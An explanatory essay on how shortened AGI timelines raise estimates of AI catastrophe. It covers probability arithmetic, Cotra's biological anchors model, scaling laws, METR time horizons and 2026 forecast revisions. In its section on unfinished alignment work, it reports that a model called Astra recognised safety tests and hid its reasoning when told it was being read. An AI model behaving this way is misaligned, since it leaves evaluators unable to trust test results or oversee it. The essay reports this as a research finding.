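# Shortened AGI timelines as a cause of higher AI catastrophe estimates

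## What do an AGI timeline and a catastrophe estimate say, and how are they linked?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the work a person can do. People who study it often forecast when it will arrive and estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, many forecasters brought their dates forward, and some also raised their probability of catastrophe. One common explanation for the link is that an earlier arrival makes catastrophe more likely because it leaves less time to prepare. That preparation includes governance (laws, standards, and agreements between companies or states) and research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

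Even if that argument is correct, it may explain only part of the rise. A shorter timeline can raise a catastrophe estimate through arithmetic alone, even for someone who thinks extra years of preparation would make no difference.

### Timelines

An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year AGI arrives. People usually quote only the median, the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

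Forecasters attach their dates to different milestones, some much harder to reach than others. In a 2014 survey of experts, the milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which meant a machine able to match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. The later AI Impacts surveys used the same term for a harder milestone, in which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A third milestone is transformative AI, which would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One person could consistently give 2040 for the 2014 version of HLMI and 2070 for the AI Impacts version, so two published dates may differ because they rely on different definitions.

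Even when the milestone is fixed, a median leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a well-known advocate of short timelines. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, four years away, but his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution is even broader, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, he gave the same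 median and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

The shape of a timeline's probability distribution also affects catastrophe estimates. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2050 and both think AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives. One gives a 95% chance that AGI will arrive by 2100, while the other, whose distribution has a long tail, gives only 55%. Their probabilities of an AI catastrophe this century are then 19% and 11%.

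The speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, is a separate question from when AGI arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reports that the median respondent to the 2014 survey put a 10% chance on superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. *My AI Opinions*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists reasons to expect a short gap or a long one. It could be short because AI might speed up its own improvement, and because in chess and Go only a few years separated the first wins over professionals from dominance over every human. It could be long because developers could run short of computing power, and because training data may make it easier to improve within the human range than beyond it. None of these reasons determines when AGI arrives, so it could come in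 2030 and improve slowly for two decades, or come in 2060 and far surpass human level within months.

### Catastrophe estimates

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It is usually nicknamed p(doom), a term people use for several different quantities. The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of them: the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance that we die shortly after AGI if AGI arrives, and the same chance for superintelligence.

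A single set of beliefs can produce very different answers to these questions. For example, someone might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 70% chance by 2100. They might also think that AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and that any catastrophe would follow soon after. Their probability of catastrophe is then 8% by 2070, 14% by 2100 and 20% given AGI. A reader who saw these figures in three different articles could easily think the forecaster was growing more worried.

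The 20% here is a conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives, or arrives in a particular year. Conditional and dated figures are often listed side by side. McAleese tabulates an average of 18% from the 2014 survey next to 10% from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). The survey figure is the chance that HLMI, once it exists, causes an existential catastrophe. Ord's figure is for unaligned AI in the 21st century, so it already accounts for the chance that nobody builds AGI before 2100. To compare the two, McAleese assumes that superintelligence will very probably arrive this century. Someone who put that chance at 50% would have to double Ord's 10% to 20% before comparing it with the survey's 18%.

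Forecasters also differ in how much safety work they assume. Ord's 10% estimate is based on the assumption that humanity will put significant effort into reducing the risk, and McAleese thinks the figure would probably be far higher without that effort.

### Putting the two together

For an estimate with a deadline, the link between date and danger is an identity:

P = Σ f(t) × r(t), summed over every year t up to the deadline.

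Here f(t) is the probability that AGI first arrives in year t, and r(t) is the conditional risk for that year. AGI can first arrive in only one year, so the yearly contributions add up. The values of f(t) may sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that AGI arrives after the deadline or never.

The formula leaves out catastrophes that weaker AI might cause before AGI, and it assumes that any catastrophe AGI causes happens in the year AGI arrives. The assumption about timing is reasonable if AGI is what McAleese calls a step risk, where danger spikes during or just after one event, unlike a state risk such as an asteroid strike, which accumulates for as long as people stay exposed. The assumption is less accurate if takeoff is slow. For example, AGI that arrives in 2068 might cause a catastrophe in 2075, which the formula would wrongly count towards "catastrophe by 2070".

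Two periods are enough to see how the sum behaves. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2050, a 40% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, and a 40% chance of coming later or never. Suppose also that the conditional risk is 30% in the early period and 10% in the late one, because the extra decades allow more preparation. The probability of catastrophe by 2100 is then

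0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 6% + 4% = 10%.

New AI results now persuade the forecaster that AGI is closer. The early period rises to 50%, the late period stays at 40%, and only 10% remains for later or never. Nothing else changes, and the sum becomes

0.5 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 15% + 4% = 19%.

The estimate has nearly doubled, but lost preparation time explains less than half of the increase.

### Three ways to a higher estimate

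Five of those nine points come from the deadline effect, which is a rise in "catastrophe by year X" that occurs because AGI is more likely to arrive before X, with conditional risk unchanged. The chance of AGI by 2100 went from 60% to 90%, so more of the possible arrivals, and whatever danger comes with them, now fall inside the period the estimate covers. Under the old timeline, the average risk of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2100 was 10% divided by 60%, or about 17%. Multiplying that same risk by the new 90% chance of AGI gives 15%, which is five points above the old estimate of 10%.

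The remaining four points arise because a larger share of arrivals now falls in the more dangerous period. If that period is more dangerous because people have had less time to prepare, these points are the preparation effect, a rise in conditional risk caused by earlier arrival. Only this effect matches the argument from lost time.

The preparation effect depends on r(t) falling as t gets later. If the risk were 20% in both periods, the same change of timeline would raise the estimate from 12% to 18%, and all six points would come from the deadline effect. Several writers assume that the risk falls. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models the probability of a catastrophic launch as declining gradually as safety work advances, and McAleese guesses at a decline of roughly one percentage point a year. Both are assumptions about how alignment research will go, since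 nobody has been able to observe r(t).

A conditional estimate has no deadline effect. "Catastrophe given AGI by 2100" is the sum above divided by the total probability of AGI by 2100, so it is an average of r(t), weighted by how likely each arrival year is. If the risk is the same in every year, moving the whole timeline forward cannot change that average. It stays at 20% in the flat example, but rises from about 17% to 21% in the sloping example because earlier arrival is riskier there. So when someone's estimate of "doom given AGI" goes up, a higher probability of AGI before the deadline cannot be the reason. It can be the reason when an estimate of catastrophe by a given date goes up, especially if the date is near. A person who was already 95% sure of AGI by 2100 has almost no room for a deadline effect on a 2100 estimate, but could have plenty on a 2040 estimate.

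A timeline and a risk estimate can also move together without either affecting the other, if they share a common cause. This could be evidence or an outlook that separately shortens the timeline and raises the risk estimate. Suppose a developer gets a large jump in ability just by training a bigger model, and nobody can explain how the new ability works. A forecaster might conclude both that AGI is near and that developers will deploy systems they do not understand, which would raise the risk whether AGI arrived in 2035 or 2075. In terms of the identity, this kind of common cause raises the curve r(t) itself, while the preparation effect is a movement along a fixed curve.

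In the worked example, let the evidence that shortened the timeline also add ten points to the conditional risk in each period:

| | Chance of AGI before 2050 / 2050–2100 | Conditional risk before 2050 / 2050–2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe given AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old timeline, old risks | 20% / 40% | 30% / 10% | 10% | 17% |
| New timeline, old risks | 50% / 40% | 30% / 10% | 19% | 21% |
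| New timeline, higher risks | 50% / 40% | 40% / 20% | 28% | 31% |

The estimate has now risen by 18 points, from 10% to 28%. In the table's order, the deadline effect adds five points, the preparation effect adds four and the new view of the danger adds nine. The split depends somewhat on that order. If the forecaster raises the risks before shortening the timeline, the new view of the danger adds six points and the deadline effect adds eight, because each additional arrival before 2100 now carries more risk. The preparation effect is four points either way. Someone who saw only the forecaster's dates and the two estimates might well attribute all 18 points to the shorter timeline.

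A common cause can also lower catastrophe estimates. Progress that brings AGI closer might also produce models that follow instructions more reliably, which could lead a forecaster to lower r(t) at every date. That reduction could cancel out a real effect of having less time to prepare, so an estimate that stayed level while timelines shortened does not prove that the lost time was harmless.

The slope of r(t) is also hard to interpret as the value of extra time, because a conditional probability reflects everything that tends to accompany a late arrival, including more preparation. Kokotajlo ran into this problem when he answered a poll by the forecaster Eli Lifland, who posts as elifland, on how the risk varies with the arrival date. His numbers for late arrivals were higher than he had expected. He said his overall estimate would be below 50% if he shared the researcher Ajeya Cotra's later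 timelines. But he did not share them, so for him AGI in 2042 partly meant strange worlds, such as one where a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a successful ban for 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI. By then computing power is cheap and plentiful, and takeoff is faster. His conditional risk for 2042 therefore combined the benefit of more preparation with the dangers of whatever had delayed AGI. He also said he was very unsure of his figures for late arrivals.

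Few forecasters have published the r(t) needed for a full calculation. Lifland wrote that, as far as he knew, no earlier survey had asked how risk depends on timelines. In October 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?*, where forecasters give a separate probability for each of five arrival periods. Most people who state a catastrophe estimate give a single percentage, sometimes with a median year for AGI and often without saying whether the percentage applies only up to a certain date.

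Catastrophe estimates did not rise in every group after 2020. Surveyed machine-learning researchers shortened their timelines considerably, but their median risk estimate barely changed. Where estimates did rise, the question is how much of the increase was due to shorter timelines, and how much of that part was a preparation effect.

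## How did GPT-3 and later scaling results bring expected arrival dates forward?

Forecasters have little to base a date on if they think AGI depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. In 2020, two results from OpenAI gave them something to extrapolate. One was a set of formulas relating a language model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The other was GPT-3, which had abilities that the much smaller GPT-2 lacked, even though the two models had almost the same design.

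### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. They measure its errors with the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss.

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls as a power law in three quantities: parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), training data, and compute. Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For compute the law is roughly

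L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant and the developer increases parameters and data along with compute. The small exponent makes progress expensive. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a drop of 11%. A thousand times the compute lowers it by 29%. But the curves were very regular, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer could train small models and predict the loss of a much larger one.

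GPT-3 followed in mid-2020 with 175 billion parameters, up from GPT-2's 1.5 billion. A user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and GPT-3 would usually translate it without further training. Some abilities depended heavily on size. A version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, while the full model got nearly all of them right.

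Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but nobody had a formula for which abilities come with a given loss. Developers still use loss as a measure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time (perplexity is loss on a different scale) and suggested it as a way to follow progress. But anyone forecasting AGI's arrival date also has to guess how much scale is enough.

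If bigger models of a known design keep gaining abilities, scale can substitute for insights that nobody has had yet. The arrival date of AGI then depends on when some developer can afford a large enough training run, which forecasters can estimate from trends in budgets and hardware prices. The weak point of this argument is its premise. Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known forecast of this kind, gave an 80% probability that the machine-learning techniques of 2020 would be enough for transformative AI, given a large but not astronomical amount of compute. Someone who put that probability at 20% could accept all her trend lines and still have a much later median arrival date.

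Scaling results like these are also a possible common cause of shorter timelines and higher catastrophe estimates.

### Cotra's biological anchors model

Cotra worked on the model at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted a draft that September. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she said she counts AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

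Her first input is the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods. The human brain serves as the main guide, or anchor. Cotra assumed a model that performs about as much computation per second as a brain, and used the scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a model of that size needs. The requirement is then

training compute = computation per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

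The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to act before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be hours or far longer for learning a hard new skill. Because the terms multiply, training with a horizon of 1,000 seconds takes 1,000 times as much computation as training with a horizon of one second. Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she spread her probability over short, medium and long ones. She also gave some weight to other anchors, including all the computation that animal brains performed over evolutionary history.

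The second input is algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result. Cotra's main evidence was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that in 2019 a developer needed about 44 times less compute to match a well-known 2012 system than its creators had used. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, reasoning that researchers could not optimise directly for a system nobody had built.

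The remaining inputs are the price of compute and the amount a developer would spend on the largest training run. She started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, assumed that figure would double about every two and a half years, and projected how spending would change. Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency gives the effective compute a developer could afford in each year. The probability of transformative AI by that year is roughly the probability that this amount exceeds the requirement, reduced to account for the chance that scaling does not work at all.

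Cotra's median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. She chose 2036 to test a 2016 claim by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who put the chance within 20 years at more than 10%. Her 15% was not much higher, so in 2020 the model mostly gave an existing view a quantitative basis. She changed her own estimate substantially two years later.

### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She now gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her odds for 2036 roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65. So whatever she had seen and worked out since 2020 had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

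GPT-3 cannot account for much of this, since OpenAI released it a month before she finished most of the work on the 2020 report. Her top-ranked reason was that she had changed her mind about what an AI system would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because such a system could quickly help to build the rest. For example, if people needed ten more years to create an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would shorten that to one year.

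The lower bar also led her to put more weight on short horizon lengths in her model, and to add an explicit anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. She had given weight to long horizons largely because she thought a transformative system must learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, but an AI that speeds up AI research might not need to. Researchers can break much of that work into short tasks, and there is plenty of code to train on.

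She also moved her dates earlier because she had underestimated FLOP per dollar in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In addition, she had extrapolated spending and research progress as fixed trends, although profitable AI products would attract more investment and AI tools might speed up research. New AI results played a smaller part. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, which modestly raised her confidence in the premise, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' predictions. However, she saw less commercial use of language models than she had expected, which pointed toward later dates.

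Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from a less demanding idea of the milestone. Someone who kept the 2020 idea and accepted only Cotra's new evidence would have moved their forecast by less. Cotra also warned of social pressure in both directions, because a big revision would make her earlier work look bad, while most of the people around her already believed in short timelines.

### Which input failed

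Many forecasters now think even 2040 is late. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the Bio Anchors model held up. Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used measured growth rates from the research organisation Epoch AI to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model, from 2023. Davidson's version accounts for AI speeding up AI research, which had moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

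Cotra and Davidson's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but they assumed that algorithmic progress would be 30% a year when it was about 200%, a tripling. Alexander blames the choice of evidence. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by a factor of about ten with the difficulty of the task, and Hernandez and Brown had studied an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains. Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the others. Even the 68% a year in her source, which she adjusted downward, was far too low.

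A simplified calculation shows how much this one number matters. Alexander puts the distance the model has to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, and says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, against an actual 10.7. At a constant rate, starting in 2020, the crossing takes:

| Assumed yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
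| 3.6 times (the original inputs) | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| 8.3 times (only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13.1 | about 2033 |
| 10.7 times (all inputs corrected) | 11.7 | about 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes more than eight of the ten years. When Crox ran Davidson's full model with Epoch's numbers, he got 2030.

Alexander says that 2030 fits the current mood among forecasters. Their agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because they have all watched the same growth in compute and algorithms. Correcting the model's inputs also did not change its guess about how much compute AGI requires, which nobody can check until AGI exists. The blogger nostalgebraist had objected early on that an elaborate model could depend on one or two loosely estimated numbers, and that objection also applies to the 2030 version. Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to timelines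 as short as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges.

### From Chinchilla to METR's time horizons

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the scaling laws. Cotra had assumed, largely from Kaplan's results, that a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data. The DeepMind team found that the most efficient use of compute was to increase data in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger should get ten times as much. They tested this with Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same compute.

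Forecasters disagreed about how this affected timelines. Cotra's forecast assumes a model about the size of a brain, so a greater need for data makes training more expensive and delays AGI. If a forecast instead fixes the level of performance, a more efficient training recipe can only bring AGI closer. Another worry was that developers would run out of text. Cotra's report had put the median requirement at about 22 trillion data points, while nostalgebraist estimated that developers had only about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text to train on.

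OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The company said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than 1/10,000 of the compute, so the scaling laws still held at the new size. An Epoch AI table of opinion after Cotra's revision gives medians of 2039 on Metaculus, 2040 for Cotra, 2043 for the forecasting group Samotsvety and 2060 for Karnofsky. These figures are historical and refer to different milestones.

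In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers could now get better results by using more compute when running a model, as well as when training it. Alexander counts this as one of only two changes in the trends he follows, and thinks it was too small to explain why Cotra's forecast was too late.

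Since 2025, forecasters have relied heavily on time horizons measured by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR has people with the relevant skills carry out software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the stricter 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter, and METR's January 2026 version of the test raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

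In METR's January 2026 table, the 50% horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The horizon doubled about six times in the 29 months between their releases, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and considers longer measurements unreliable with its present tasks.

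A horizon that doubles steadily is easy to extrapolate, but the forecaster still has to decide what horizon would count as AGI, just as Cotra had to decide how much compute would be enough. The tasks also have clear success criteria, which much real work lacks.

### Longer timelines in 2025, shorter ones in 2026

In 2025 several well-known forecasters moved their expected dates later, although AI was improving faster than its long-run trend. Ryan Greenblatt explains his own change in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought it plausible that large increases in reinforcement learning would give models an eight-hour task horizon by then, but GPT-5 fell well short. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. Greenblatt considered this fast progress, but without the jump required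 for the shortest timelines.

He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. His probability that this would first become possible from 2029 through 2032 therefore rose from 25% to 30%.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which coding agents greatly accelerate AI research during 2027 and superintelligence exists by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*. By early 2026, the team's forecast for fully autonomous coding had also slipped to the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report drawing on The Guardian. The report quotes Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how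 uneven AI performance is.

Within months, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, shortened its timelines again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder, which is an earlier milestone than AGI, is an AI so capable that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

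In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They relied less on METR's horizons because they could not say which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an automated coder around May 2028.

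The forecast date is sensitive to the current uplift, which nobody knows well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought selection effects had pushed the result down. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic employees reported an average of about 4. With the other numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also reports that extrapolations from revenue and from time horizons gave results close to the uplift result. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for extra confidence, but cautioned that the same people had chosen the parameters for all of them.

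### METR's November 2026 report

The largest recent revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after METR staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company. METR estimated that the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI itself.

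In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She now works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She estimated that doubling the overall rate of AI progress would require researchers' labour to speed up about tenfold. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Developing them takes compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to speed up about four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of about twelve. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation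 leads to superintelligence within a year.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their August forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of reaching that speed by November had been less than 4%. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier median for that milestone, as reported by Ord, was 2030.

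Outsiders can't easily check the evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's unsigned blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Applying that share to an acceleration of 1.9 gives the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use, but applying it to 1.4 gives only 1.3.

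In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply. The length of tasks that models could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam and METR could both be right, since they looked at different companies and Anthropic has not released comparable data. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to do the messy work that Naam describes, so his figures are evidence against arrival dates based on benchmark scores alone.

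In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the AI Futures revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress. Recent forecasting records partly support him. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also expected slower progress, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

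METR's report also gives people a reason to expect a faster takeoff, which could raise their catastrophe estimates separately from the shorter timeline.

### How far apart forecasts are now

Published dates in 2026 run from next year to the middle of the century:

| Source and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
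| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

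The first Metaculus question, on "weakly general AI", requires one system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game from limited play. The second question is harder, and its criteria include assembling a model car from its instructions. The median forecast date for the first question moved later between 2025 and July 2026, even though models were improving quickly, possibly because a single system has to meet every criterion and developers have little commercial interest in some of them.

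The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which it gave a median probability of 80%. A person who held both views would put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later. The AI Futures forecasts instead assume no deliberate slowdown by governments or the companies.

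The gap would probably be large even without these differences, because the panel's milestone is close to the one that Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028. Timing may explain some of the gap. The panel answered in April and May 2026, and the Metaculus figures are from July, so neither group had seen METR's November report.

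## Why would less time before AGI mean more danger?

The argument from lost time runs as follows:

1. Making AGI safe takes work, and part of that work takes calendar time however many people join in.
2. Nobody has finished it.
3. AGI will arrive once developers can build it, whether or not the safety work is complete.
4. An earlier arrival therefore means that people will have done less of the work.
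5. The less of it they have done, the more likely a catastrophe is.

Less time before AGI means more danger only if the lost years would have reduced the risk, a step people often leave out of the argument. Suppose alignment takes 25 years of research and an incomplete solution is worthless. A forecaster who moves AGI from 15 years away to 5 then has no reason to raise the conditional risk, because researchers would have failed on either date. An optimist who thinks alignment will take two years has no reason to raise it either, because five years would be enough. Lost time matters most to people who think researchers might only just finish, and to people who think partial solutions help. Partial solutions probably do help somewhat, since a monitor that catches half of an AI's attempts at sabotage is better than no monitor. But forecasters who expect failure on any realistic date have little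 reason to raise their estimates when timelines shorten.

### Unfinished work and a date that may not wait

Hardly anyone claims to have solved alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued that far fewer people worked on the problem than outsiders supposed, and that their research was not on track. The field has grown since then, but its basic tools are still unreliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a safety test, so its good behaviour there proves little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The serious disagreement is over how much work remains, and guesses range from a year or two of concentrated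 effort to many years.

It is less clear whether companies will delay AGI until the missing research is done. Each company has a reason not to slow down first, because its rivals can use the delay to win customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI amended its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. Companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, but a pause that short adds very little time if the missing research takes years.

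Governments could delay AGI for much longer, and a forecast of early arrival might frighten them into doing so, which would help make that forecast wrong. The first official reactions to a proposed slowdown in September 2026 were discouraging. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. For now it seems reasonable to assume that AGI will not be delayed for long, but this depends on politics and could change quickly.

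### Research that more people cannot speed up

The most developed argument that calendar time matters comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. In 2022 he distinguished serial research, whose steps must follow one another, from parallel research, which many people can do at once. In his toy example, an alignment problem takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding people doesn't shorten any of them.

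In this example, researchers have just enough time if AGI is 26 years away. Bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if whatever brought it forward also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares was replying to people who defend their AI capabilities research by saying that it advances alignment even more. He thought they were usually giving up scarce serial time to get parallel work done sooner.

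Soares expected alignment to need serial time because of how theoretical fields have developed. Researchers often build on subtly wrong concepts until a younger generation has enough technical training to see the problem clearly and enough distance from the old ideas to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people join near the end. He also thought that alignment researchers do not "stack", because talented newcomers tend to start new directions instead of speeding up someone else's, so quadrupling a team does not cut the time to a quarter.

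Critics replied that extra people can help even if their work doesn't stack, because they can try different directions when nobody knows which is right. If the chance that a research idea's value exceeds x falls as x^−a, the value of the best of n independent ideas grows roughly as n^(1/a). With a = 2, ten times as many researchers produce a best idea about three times as good, and with a just above 1 it is nearly ten times as good. One critic estimated in 2022 that fewer than 500 people had ever worked on the problem, which leaves plenty of room for this effect. Adding people doesn't remove the need for calendar time, though, because every idea still takes a minimum number of years to develop and test.

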